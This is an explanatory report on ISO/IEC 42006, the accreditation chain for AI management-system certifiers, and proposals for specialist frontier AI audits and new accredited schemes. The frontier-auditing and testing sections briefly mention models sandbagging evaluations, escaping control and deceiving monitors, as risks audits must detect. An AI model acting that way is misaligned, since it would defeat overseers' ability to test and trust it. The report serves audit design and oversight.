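# ISO/IEC 42006 and the accreditation of bodies that certify AI management systems

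## How certification and accreditation of AI management systems work

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for the organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. An AI management system (AIMS) is the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its development, provision or use of AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets the requirements for the management system itself. A company that wants a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body, an independent organisation that audits the company's management system and decides whether to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what the certification body's auditors must know, how much time they must spend on an audit, and which services the body may not sell to the companies it certifies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International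 Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. Two months earlier, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services. For an accredited certificate, an auditor examines the company's management system, an accreditation body examines the auditor's employer, and other accreditation bodies examine that accreditation body. It is unclear whether anyone in this chain is competent to judge how a frontier developer governs catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or of humans losing control over AI.

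### What a management-system standard requires

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The best known is ISO 9001, which covers quality. A manufacturer with an ISO 9001 certificate has procedures for finding defects and correcting their causes, and an auditor has seen those procedures at work but has not judged the goods themselves. ISO/IEC 27001 applies the same approach to information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 extended it to AI in December 2023. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction by the Estonian standards body, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems.

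Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management adopts an AI policy and sets objectives. Staff assess the risks from the organisation's AI systems and carry out a separate impact assessment of how those systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation then chooses controls, or safeguards against the risks it has found, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A of the standard. A statement of applicability lists the controls it applies or excludes, with reasons. Internal auditors periodically check whether people follow the system, and top management reviews the results and orders changes. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025) adds that such a system helps a company manage data quality and monitor its AI systems throughout their life.

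Under the standard, a company decides for itself how much risk it will accept and which objectives it will pursue. The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the required steps in making those decisions and then acted on them.

### Who checks whom

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other organizations. A body that certifies AI management systems must meet two of these standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI.

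An accreditation body, usually one per country, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. Britain's is UKAS, America's is ANAB and India's is NABCB. NABCB has put the checklist it uses online. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* lists the clauses of both standards, and the applicant has to show beside each clause where its manuals and procedures address it. A certificate is accredited if the certification body issues it within the scope of its accreditation. Certification bodies can also sell certificates without accreditation, but then no accreditation body has confirmed their competence.

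Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, but no higher authority exists to apply it, so they evaluate one another. ANAB's *International Recognition* attributes the American body's standing to these peer assessments, and UKAS explains its own standing the same way. Accreditation bodies do much of this work through regional groups. Peers evaluate the European group every four years, using a process that European Accreditation compares to the evaluation of a single national body.

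| Organisation under assessment | What it must meet | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops, provides or uses AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body |
| Certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | National accreditation body |
| National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Peers from other accreditation bodies |
| Regional group of accreditation bodies | Requirements of Global ACI, the worldwide organisation | Peers, through Global ACI |

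The chain of oversight ends with accreditation bodies evaluating one another. They have a reason to be strict, because a careless body lowers the value of everyone's certificates, but also a reason to be lenient, because each of them will be evaluated in turn.

### Global ACI and mutual recognition

Until the end of 2025, two worldwide organisations ran this system. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) dealt with the accreditation of certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) with that of laboratories and inspection bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the work of both on 1 January 2026, as announced in its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). It adopted the short name Global ACI that April (Global ACI, 2026). The merger was meant to end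 duplication, according to the Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network*. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global ACI* lists certification bodies, laboratories, biobanks and producers of reference materials within the new organisation's field. Global ACI has 126 accreditation bodies as full members.

Global ACI runs a Multilateral Recognition Arrangement. An accreditation body that passes peer evaluation can sign it, and the signatories accept one another's accredited certificates and reports as technically equivalent. The Swiss Accreditation Service gives the example of a Swiss test report that South Korea or the United States can accept without further testing. For bodies that certify management systems, the arrangement covers accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1.

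Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators, explains how to refer to the arrangement in regulations and specifications. A legislature that wanted outside assurance about AI companies could therefore require an accredited certificate instead of building its own system, but it would also take on any weaknesses in the existing one.

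A second accreditation can still be useful despite mutual recognition between accreditation bodies. In March 2026 BSI, a British certification body, obtained accreditation from ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, although it already held the same accreditation from UKAS and from the Dutch body, RvA (BSI, 2026). It advertised that it was the only certification body with all three. Presumably some customers still prefer a mark from an accreditation body they know.

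ISO's survey of certificates first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. The survey counts only certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and issued by certification bodies accredited by a signatory of the recognition arrangement. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for quality management (ISO 9001), 739,390 for environmental management (ISO 14001), and 599,532 for occupational health and safety (ISO 45001). The remaining certificates, about 330,000, cover all the other standards, including those for information security and AI management systems.

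### The three-year cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the steps for certifying management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 adjusts several of them for AI. NABCB's checklist shows how the two standards are used together.

The client first tells the certification body which sites and activities it wants the certificate to cover, known as the scope. It must also disclose which relevant processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped with the management system. The certification body reviews the application, checks that it is competent to do the job, and either accepts or declines with reasons. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to identify the client's role, since a company may produce AI, provide it to others, buy it in, or do several of these. The certification body must also ensure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This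 rule is important because the client proposes the scope and could otherwise leave out the difficult parts of its business.

Before the audit starts, the client must tell the certification body about any information related to its AI management system that it cannot show the auditors because it is confidential or sensitive, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then judges whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the client arranges access.

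In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors examine how the management system is designed. They review the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the client's AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. They also warn the client of anything that could become a nonconformity, which is an audit finding that the client fails to meet a specific requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require a full report on stage 1, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written one. The certification body must review this report before going on to stage 2 and confirm that the stage 2 team has the necessary competence.

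In stage 2, the auditors test practice by interviewing staff, watching people at work and inspecting records. They work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they must evaluate whether the client has implemented the AIMS and confirm that it follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They must also make sure that the client has used its risk assessment to identify the necessary controls, which gives them some say over substance as well as procedure. For each nonconformity, they record the requirement and the evidence, but they may not suggest a cause or a remedy.

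The auditors make a recommendation on certification, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that the decision be made by people who did not carry out the audit. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity, meaning one that puts the management system's intended results in doubt. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan of correction is enough. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

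The three-year certification cycle starts with the certification decision. The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months of that decision, and a second follows in the next year. Surveillance audits are conducted on site but need not cover the whole system. They always cover the client's internal audits and management reviews, its handling of complaints, its response to earlier nonconformities and any changes it has made. AWS completed its first surveillance audit with no findings in November 2025, a year after it announced its certificate. Auditing and deciding are less strictly separated at this stage. If the audit finds nothing serious, the certification body may keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's conclusion alone, provided that competent staff monitor its surveillance work in general.

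Between visits, the client must report major changes to its organisation or management system without delay. The certification body can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for instance to investigate a complaint, but it must have already told clients the conditions for such visits.

In the third year, before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers every requirement again and reviews the whole cycle, and the certification body makes a new decision. The certification body must suspend the certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the certification requirements, or if the client does not allow audits at the required frequency. If the client does not fix the problem in the time allowed, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

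### How ISO/IEC 42006 came about and what it adds

SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology (JTC 1), wrote ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025, foreword). It had already written ISO/IEC 42001.

New standards usually pass through three drafts (ISO, 2025). Experts study a committee draft until they reach consensus. National member bodies then vote on a draft international standard, which needs the approval of at least 75 per cent of those voting, and vote again to confirm a final draft. The draft international standard for ISO/IEC 42006 won approval to go forward as a final draft on 17 October 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*. The final draft dates from January 2025, and iTeh Standards (2025) lists 6 July 2025 as the publication date.

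Amazon and Anthropic therefore received their certificates while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. The AI Governance Handbook regards third-party certification of AI management systems as credible only from the second half of 2025, once the standard was in place. On that view, the early certificates became fully credible only later, if at all, when auditors returned under the new rules.

SC 42 scaled back some of its plans before publication. A marked-up copy of the final draft, dated January 2025 (ISO, 2025), still shows headings for "Audit methodology" and "Specific elements of the AIMS audit", as well as a binding template for certificates. The published table of contents has neither heading, though some of the material may survive elsewhere, and the template is now only an illustration. In the draft, SC 42 also wrote that the document "ensures the comparability and reproducibility of certificates".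 Under the more modest published scope, the requirements help certification bodies demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability, and accreditation bodies may use them as criteria.

The published standard follows the structure of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and supplements it clause by clause. Its longest additions concern the knowledge and experience of auditors and the calculation of audit time. Auditors need, for example, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and an annex sets a binding method for calculating audit time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that bodies certifying against ISO/IEC 42001 may not advise their clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management.

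Several shorter additions also tighten the general rules:

- A certification body may not outsource its ISO/IEC 42001 work to another organisation, although it can still contract individual auditors and specialists from outside.
- It must hold insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the turnover of the clients it audits. A note excludes product liability, so the cover concerns a client's breach of its organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001.
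- Before auditing remotely it must analyse and document the risks of doing so, and it may not proceed if they make the audit ineffective.
- The risk assessment under audit must extend to services the client shares with others or buys in, such as the facilities on which its AI system runs.

The last of these matters for AI companies in particular, because many of them train and run their models on somebody else's computers.

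### Catastrophic-risk governance and frontier safety frameworks

Catastrophic-risk governance is how a developer identifies, limits and makes decisions about risks of mass casualties or loss of control over AI. It covers, for example, whether to release a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, who in the company may decide, and what evidence they must have. Several frontier developers have set out their approach in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. Typically, the developer names a capability, describes how it will test for it, and commits to stronger security or a delayed release if a model crosses a threshold.

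The documentation for a framework of this kind resembles what management-system auditors routinely review, including a policy, assigned roles and records. If a developer brought its framework within the scope of its AIMS, the auditors in stage 2 could check by sampling whether staff followed it, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised before a release and whether the right person signed the decision. To judge whether those tests would have caught the danger, or whether the threshold was low enough, the auditors would need to know a good deal about frontier models and how they fail.

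## Two opposed views on who should judge catastrophic-risk governance

A frontier developer that wants an outsider to judge how it governs catastrophic risk gets two kinds of advice. Standards, accreditation and certification bodies recommend an accredited certificate as a sound basis for outside assurance about AI. A group of AI policy researchers and model testers recommends specialist frontier auditors, outside reviewers chosen for their knowledge of frontier models and given deep access to them. The two groups seldom address each other. The certifiers write mostly about ordinary businesses that build or buy AI, and the researchers write mostly about a handful of developers, so readers have to infer their disagreement from what each has published.

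### The case for accredited certification

The case begins with the complaint that anyone can sell an AI audit and that buyers have little means of telling a thorough one from a cursory one. When BSI (2025) published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and "radically different levels of assessment". It said that hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance and that many of the services came from AI developers themselves. In BSI's survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries, 63 per cent of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

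Four months later BSI repeated the warning, but now called the providers "unchecked or unaccredited". By then the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited BSI itself. BSI sells both the standard and the certificates, so it gains if buyers come to distrust unaccredited competitors, though its complaint may well be right.

The proposed remedy is a common set of rules, beginning with competence. ISO argues that AI raises unusual problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, so auditors "need specialised knowledge and clear rules for conducting assessments". ISO sells the rules for 159 Swiss francs, so a customer or regulator can check what an auditor had to know. Someone who commissions tests of a frontier model mostly has to rely on the tester's reputation. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the English and Welsh institute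 of chartered accountants, adds that one person rarely has all the technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills an AI audit needs. A large certification body can assemble a team that has them.

A second safeguard is the rule that people outside the audit team must make the certification decision. Auditors spend days with a client's staff and may hope to come back next year, so they have more reason to be lenient than a colleague who sees only the file. Small specialist firms would find it harder to keep auditing separate from certification decisions.

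Accreditation bodies, in turn, supervise the certifiers. In September 2025 UKAS described its preparations to accredit bodies for ISO/IEC 42001. It had formed a technical advisory committee to "define what good looks like", contracted AI specialists, and begun witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, in which accreditation staff watch a certifier's auditors at work. It presented this supervision as a way to safeguard the public interest. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same case for the American board, whose accreditation is meant to oversee the competence, consistency and impartiality of those who give assurances about AI.

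Another attraction, according to ICAEW, is that ISO/IEC 42006 should help countries recognise one another's AI certifications and so make it easier for certified companies to enter foreign markets. This could matter more for frontier AI than for most products, because companies in rival countries develop it and their governments may hesitate to trust an auditor that only one side has approved. None of the certifiers makes this point about rivals, but it follows from what they say.

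Finally, the firms and procedures are in place, although people who understand AI well enough to audit it are scarce. In September 2025 UKAS listed seven certification bodies close to completing its process, among them Intertek, LRQA and Schellman, and another twelve with applications under way. It granted the first accreditation, to BSI, that November. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the pilot has since ended and UKAS's ordinary operations team now handles applications. The American programme opened earlier, in January 2024, and ANAB counted fifteen applicant and accredited bodies by that August. However, BSI reports a "shortage of qualified auditors in the AI market".

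### Whether the certifiers claim to reach catastrophic risk

Some supporters describe the benefits broadly. Brenda Bissell and Mary Kolberg of ANAB wrote in May 2024 that accredited certification was "an answer and a roadmap" for responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI governance. Matt Gantley, chief executive of UKAS, expected it to strengthen confidence "across industry, public services and wider society".

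Others describe the scope of certification more narrowly. Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at ICAEW and sits on BSI's AI committee, calls ISO/IEC 42006 a helpful tool but stresses that it applies to "a very specific audit", that of a management system against ISO/IEC 42001. She says people sometimes wrongly assume that it covers every kind of AI audit. ANAB likewise explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify products or services. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page written before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, says accreditation ensures that AI systems are "rigorously tested and validated before deployment", which is more than management system certification can guarantee. Even so, the safety concerns it lists are privacy, algorithmic bias and unintended consequences.

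None of these statements from BSI, UKAS, ISO or ANAB claims that accredited certification covers catastrophic risk. ANSI, the American standards institute to which ANAB belongs, comes closest. Its July 2026 blog post, *What Is the AI Singularity?*, discusses the possibility that AI will surpass human intelligence and improve itself without human help. ANSI concedes that "no standard specifically addresses the singularity itself", then offers ISO/IEC 42001 and several related standards as a foundation for responsible development. The post also classes large language models as narrow AI, designed for a specific task, whereas people who test frontier models choose them for scrutiny because they are general-purpose. In September 2026 ANSI was still promoting ISO/IEC 42006 in the usual terms, as support for "competent and impartial certification".

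Supporters of certification who want it to cover catastrophic risk therefore have to extend the argument themselves. They could start from the overlap between a frontier safety framework and the documents that management-system auditors already review. If a developer included its framework in the scope of the certificate, the certification body would have to find people competent to audit it or decline the work, and the accreditation body would check that it made that choice honestly. On this reasoning, the existing system would provide independence and supervision, and hired specialists would provide the knowledge.

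ISO allows for such an extension, since it says that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of broader schemes for assessing AI products, processes or services. A purpose-built scheme could specify what auditors must look for. Without one, the argument depends on certification bodies recognising what they do not know, and on accreditation bodies noticing when a certification body fails to do so.

### The case for specialist frontier auditors

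Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote a different kind of audit. Kahn reported its launch in Fortune in January 2026, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that the most capable systems need guardrails and that the companies should not be the only ones to certify them. AVERI intends to run pilot audits but does not plan to become the auditor itself.

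*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposal. The paper has more than forty authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some of the authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers and would presumably do some of the new auditing, so the certifiers are not the only ones with a commercial or institutional interest.

In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Frontier AI here means general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.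 The first three include catastrophic risks. Somebody might use a model to develop a biological weapon, a model might escape human control, or a thief might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without safeguards.

Much of their argument concerns access. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since publishing how a model could help build a weapon might help somebody build one. Outsiders who see only public information must then trust the company. Testing a model from outside has limits too. Some capabilities appear only when a skilled tester draws them out, and a model may deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. To estimate the worst case, auditors need to examine a version of the model with its safeguards removed. An auditor who only read the company's test report and confirmed that the right manager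 had signed it would not learn whether the tests had missed a capability, whether the model had sandbagged, or what it could do without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues do not want auditors to look only at models, however. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and wrongly concludes that the whole is safe. They describe four ways this can happen:

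- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal model or a customer's special version goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, a connected tool or a system setting after the audit, and the old findings no longer describe the system in use.
- Components that are safe alone become dangerous together, for instance when software lets a model take many actions in a row.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that hold the model weights are not.

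For these reasons they treat the company as the most important unit of analysis, and want auditors to study its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Brundage was still arguing for auditing organisations in April 2026, in an interview about independent auditors and the weaknesses of California's and New York's new AI laws (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). On this point the specialists are closer to the certifiers than their emphasis on testing suggests, because a management system is also a property of the organisation. A certificate that covered only one product that performed well would risk the first of the errors above.

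### AVERI's four assurance levels

How much an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts and what the auditors may see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each indicating how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
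| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
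| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, verified hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier system audited to at least AAL-1 and the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were unsure of both dates. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and they suggest uses such as checking that the United States and China are keeping to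 an agreement on AI safety.

Their example of an AAL-2 finding illustrates how the two camps differ. The auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. A certification auditor could confirm the second point from records and interviews, but would need model access and colleagues who know how to test it to reproduce the capability tests.

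An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not fit neatly on the scale. Certification auditors interview staff and inspect records of decisions, much as in the organisational half of AAL-2. But they may do so without testing any model, and even AAL-1 includes such tests.

The specialists also worry that findings will go out of date, because AI systems change constantly and a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw or downgrade it when those conditions change. They see information security certification, which requires organisations to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses, as a partial precedent. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year and again after each major release or serious incident, and would use automated monitoring for whatever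 changes fastest.

No one organisation is likely to have all the expertise this requires. Auditors need at least a deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and some questions require a specialist in a field such as biological weapons. A lead auditor would hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. Large professional firms could take part alongside small testing organisations.

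Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing in their sense "does not yet exist" and that nobody has agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for it. Most outside testers get the same access as ordinary users, and those who get more depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. The strongest case for specialist auditors is thus largely a case for something its supporters still have to build, whereas accredited certification bodies are already taking clients.

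### Checking compliance with a safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal. It shares several authors with AVERI's paper, including Brundage. By May 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, but outsiders, and often a company's own board, could not easily tell whether staff were following them. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning reviews.

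The paper distinguishes compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company does what its framework says, from adequacy reviews, in which the outsider judges whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough for the risks. A company with a weak framework could still pass a compliance review. Certification auditors are used to checking compliance, so the two camps probably disagree least about that kind of review.

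Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
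| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run a review and protect confidential information but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have small staffs and no record of compliance work. Since no kind of firm does well on every criterion, Homewood and colleagues favour combinations for all but the simplest review. Their "minimalist" option is a Big Four firm alone. A more ambitious review would add an evaluation firm, and a comprehensive one would pair the Big Four firm with experts in the relevant domains. They suggest repeating either of these larger reviews every twelve months.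 Some advocates of outside scrutiny for frontier developers would therefore still put a generalist auditor in the lead.

This comparison has no separate category for accredited certification bodies. It mentions ISO/IEC 42001 under AI audit firms, small specialised companies such as BABL AI and Holistic AI that check compliance with the standard and with various laws. Homewood and colleagues observe that these firms' expertise usually centres on "downstream applications rather than foundation models", which may limit their ability to deal with frontier systems. They also consider the firms' security too light, because the firms' usual clients have less to protect than a bank or a defence contractor.

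It is unclear how far those criticisms apply to a body like BSI. BSI audits the same standard but is a much larger organisation, which may bring it closer to the Big Four in experience and security. The doubt about frontier expertise would remain. The paper treats another ISO certificate more favourably, mentioning Anthropic's certification for information security (ISO 27001) as a sign that outside security reviews can work for frontier developers.

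Even a well-chosen reviewer may find little to check, because some commitments are so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them. Homewood and colleagues quote a provision under which Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and suggest replacing such clauses with definite conditions that trigger a consultation. Otherwise a review can become box-ticking. A certification auditor would face the same difficulty, since it is hard to record a nonconformity against a clause that permits an action without requiring it.

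### The questions on which the views part

Six questions divide the two camps, and evidence can help with each of them.

- What should the outsider judge? Certification auditors compare a management system with ISO/IEC 42001. Specialists would also test whether the company's claims about its models are true. The hardest matter is whether its thresholds and safeguards are good enough, for which Brundage and colleagues admit that no generally accepted criteria exist.
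- Who is competent to judge it? Both camps would bring in experts. They differ on whether somebody trained mainly in auditing management systems can lead the work, since a leader who does not know how frontier models fail may not realise which expert is missing.
- How much time does the work take? AVERI's levels start at a few weeks on a single system. Certification bodies work from a formula for audit days and then visit annually, which is close to the rhythm that Brundage and colleagues propose for governance but far too slow for a model that changes every month.
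- What makes an auditor independent? A certification body may not advise the companies it certifies, but its clients pay it. Brundage and colleagues would add limits on financial stakes and on dependence upon any one client, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to stop developers paying their auditors directly. Their own experts have ties to cut, as many hold shares in frontier companies.
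- Who supervises the auditors? Certifiers rely on national accreditation bodies. Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation, but from a new programme, backed by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could fine auditors or revoke their credentials, and might have a second auditor repeat an audit. They fear that standards revised over years cannot keep up with AI capabilities that change within months.
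- What has each approach achieved? Certification has a long history in other industries and very little in frontier AI. The specialists have a few early cases, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. They also cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Those institutes were testing models for governments, so their success is only partial evidence for private auditors who would have to judge a whole company.

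## Proposals for a new accredited scheme for frontier AI risk

Under some proposals, an accreditation body or government agency would still vet the organisations that assess AI developers and could remove bad ones. But the assessors would apply criteria and meet competence rules written for catastrophic risk, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006 provides.

Brundage and colleagues ask for a new accreditation programme for frontier auditors. Fathom, a philanthropically funded American nonprofit, has pushed the idea furthest in legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards set by the state. The licence would come from a government instead of an accreditation body, but both arrangements provide for supervision of the assessor.

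### What each kind of assessment would judge

ISO and IEC publish standards for conformity assessment, which means checking whether something meets stated requirements. Accreditation bodies apply different standards to organisations depending on what those organisations assess. The designers of a frontier AI scheme could build on any of six of these standards, and their choice would determine what assessors examined.

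A developer might announce that its model is below its biological-weapons threshold. This means that the company has tested how much the model could help someone make such a weapon, and that the result was below the level at which its frontier safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

| Standard | Who works under it | What they would ask about the claim | What they could leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
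| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Does the company have a working procedure for setting thresholds, testing models and acting on the results? | Whether the claim is true |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Do the individual testers or auditors have the necessary skills? | Whether they used them well on this model |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | How does the model score on a defined test, and how uncertain is the score? | Whether the test captures the real danger |
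| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Do the model and its safeguards, as examined, meet the requirements? | Whether the finding holds after a change |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Does the model meet published requirements for a safe model? | Whether those requirements are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate and verify claims | Does the evidence support the claim? | Whether the company chose a sensible threshold |

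A laboratory would examine the model more directly than a management-system auditor does. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose and to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. If the customer wants a pass or fail result, the laboratory and the customer must also agree on a decision rule, which sets how to account for that uncertainty. For example, if the threshold is 60 points on a test of laboratory knowledge and the model scores 57, give or take 5, one rule would place the model below the threshold, but a more cautious rule would not allow that conclusion. Showing that the test measures danger at all is harder, because a model may deliberately underperform and no laboratory can run the decisive experiment of letting volunteers build a weapon.

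Inspection leaves more room for expertise because ISO/IEC 17020 allows inspectors to use professional judgement when assessing an object against general requirements. This is useful in a field with few detailed requirements. Biologists and model testers could examine the model with its safeguards turned off and conclude that the company's tests had missed something. Their report would cover only the version they examined.

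Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 would be the most ambitious option. The steps resemble those of management-system certification, but the certifier evaluates the product itself. It therefore needs a published document defining an acceptable model, and each model update would raise the question of whether the certificate still applied.

Under ISO/IEC 17029, a body assesses the claim itself, as auditors of greenhouse-gas statements already do. The standard separates verification, which concerns things that have already happened, from validation, which concerns forecasts. A body could verify a developer's claim that its model stayed below the developer's threshold in the March tests. If the developer also claimed that the model would stay below the threshold after customers had retrained it, the body could only validate that claim, by judging whether the assumptions were plausible.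 This standard is the closest match to what the specialists want, since they ask auditors to find out whether a developer's claims are true. But because the developer sets the threshold, a verifier could correctly confirm that a model was below a threshold that was much too high.

Certifying people would support the other routes more than compete with them. ANAB already accredits bodies that certify people in AI, as well as bodies that certify management systems. Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certifier must base its scheme on an analysis of the job, examine candidates against it and recertify them periodically. A certificate for evaluators of biological risk would therefore need an agreed description of their work.

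The most sensible design probably combines several of these. An accredited laboratory could run the tests, a verification body could use the laboratory's report to judge the claim, and a management-system auditor could check that the company acts on bad results as well as good ones.

### The British government's comparison of routes

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology faced a similar choice for AI assurance as a whole. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the department counted more than 524 companies in a market worth about £1.01 billion and acknowledged that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

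The department compared three remedies. Professional certification or registration would test individuals. Process certification would put a quality mark on a particular procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Accreditation would assess the firms. The department excluded the certification of AI products from the exercise.

It considered building a profession the most promising near-term option, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. Even for auditors, it thought an immediate regulated body and professional standard might be premature, since nobody had yet settled which skills the work requires. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Employers mostly trained both groups in-house.

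The UK government judged the market too immature for the other two routes, process certification and accreditation, to bring their full benefits. Best practice was still emerging, so certifying a process could imply a consensus that did not exist and make the process harder for firms to update. Certification could also be slow, taking six months to a year on average under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products. General requirements for accreditation would be hard to write because assurance firms offered such different services, and there were few standards to base them on. The government considered accredited management-system certification the most feasible version for the time being.

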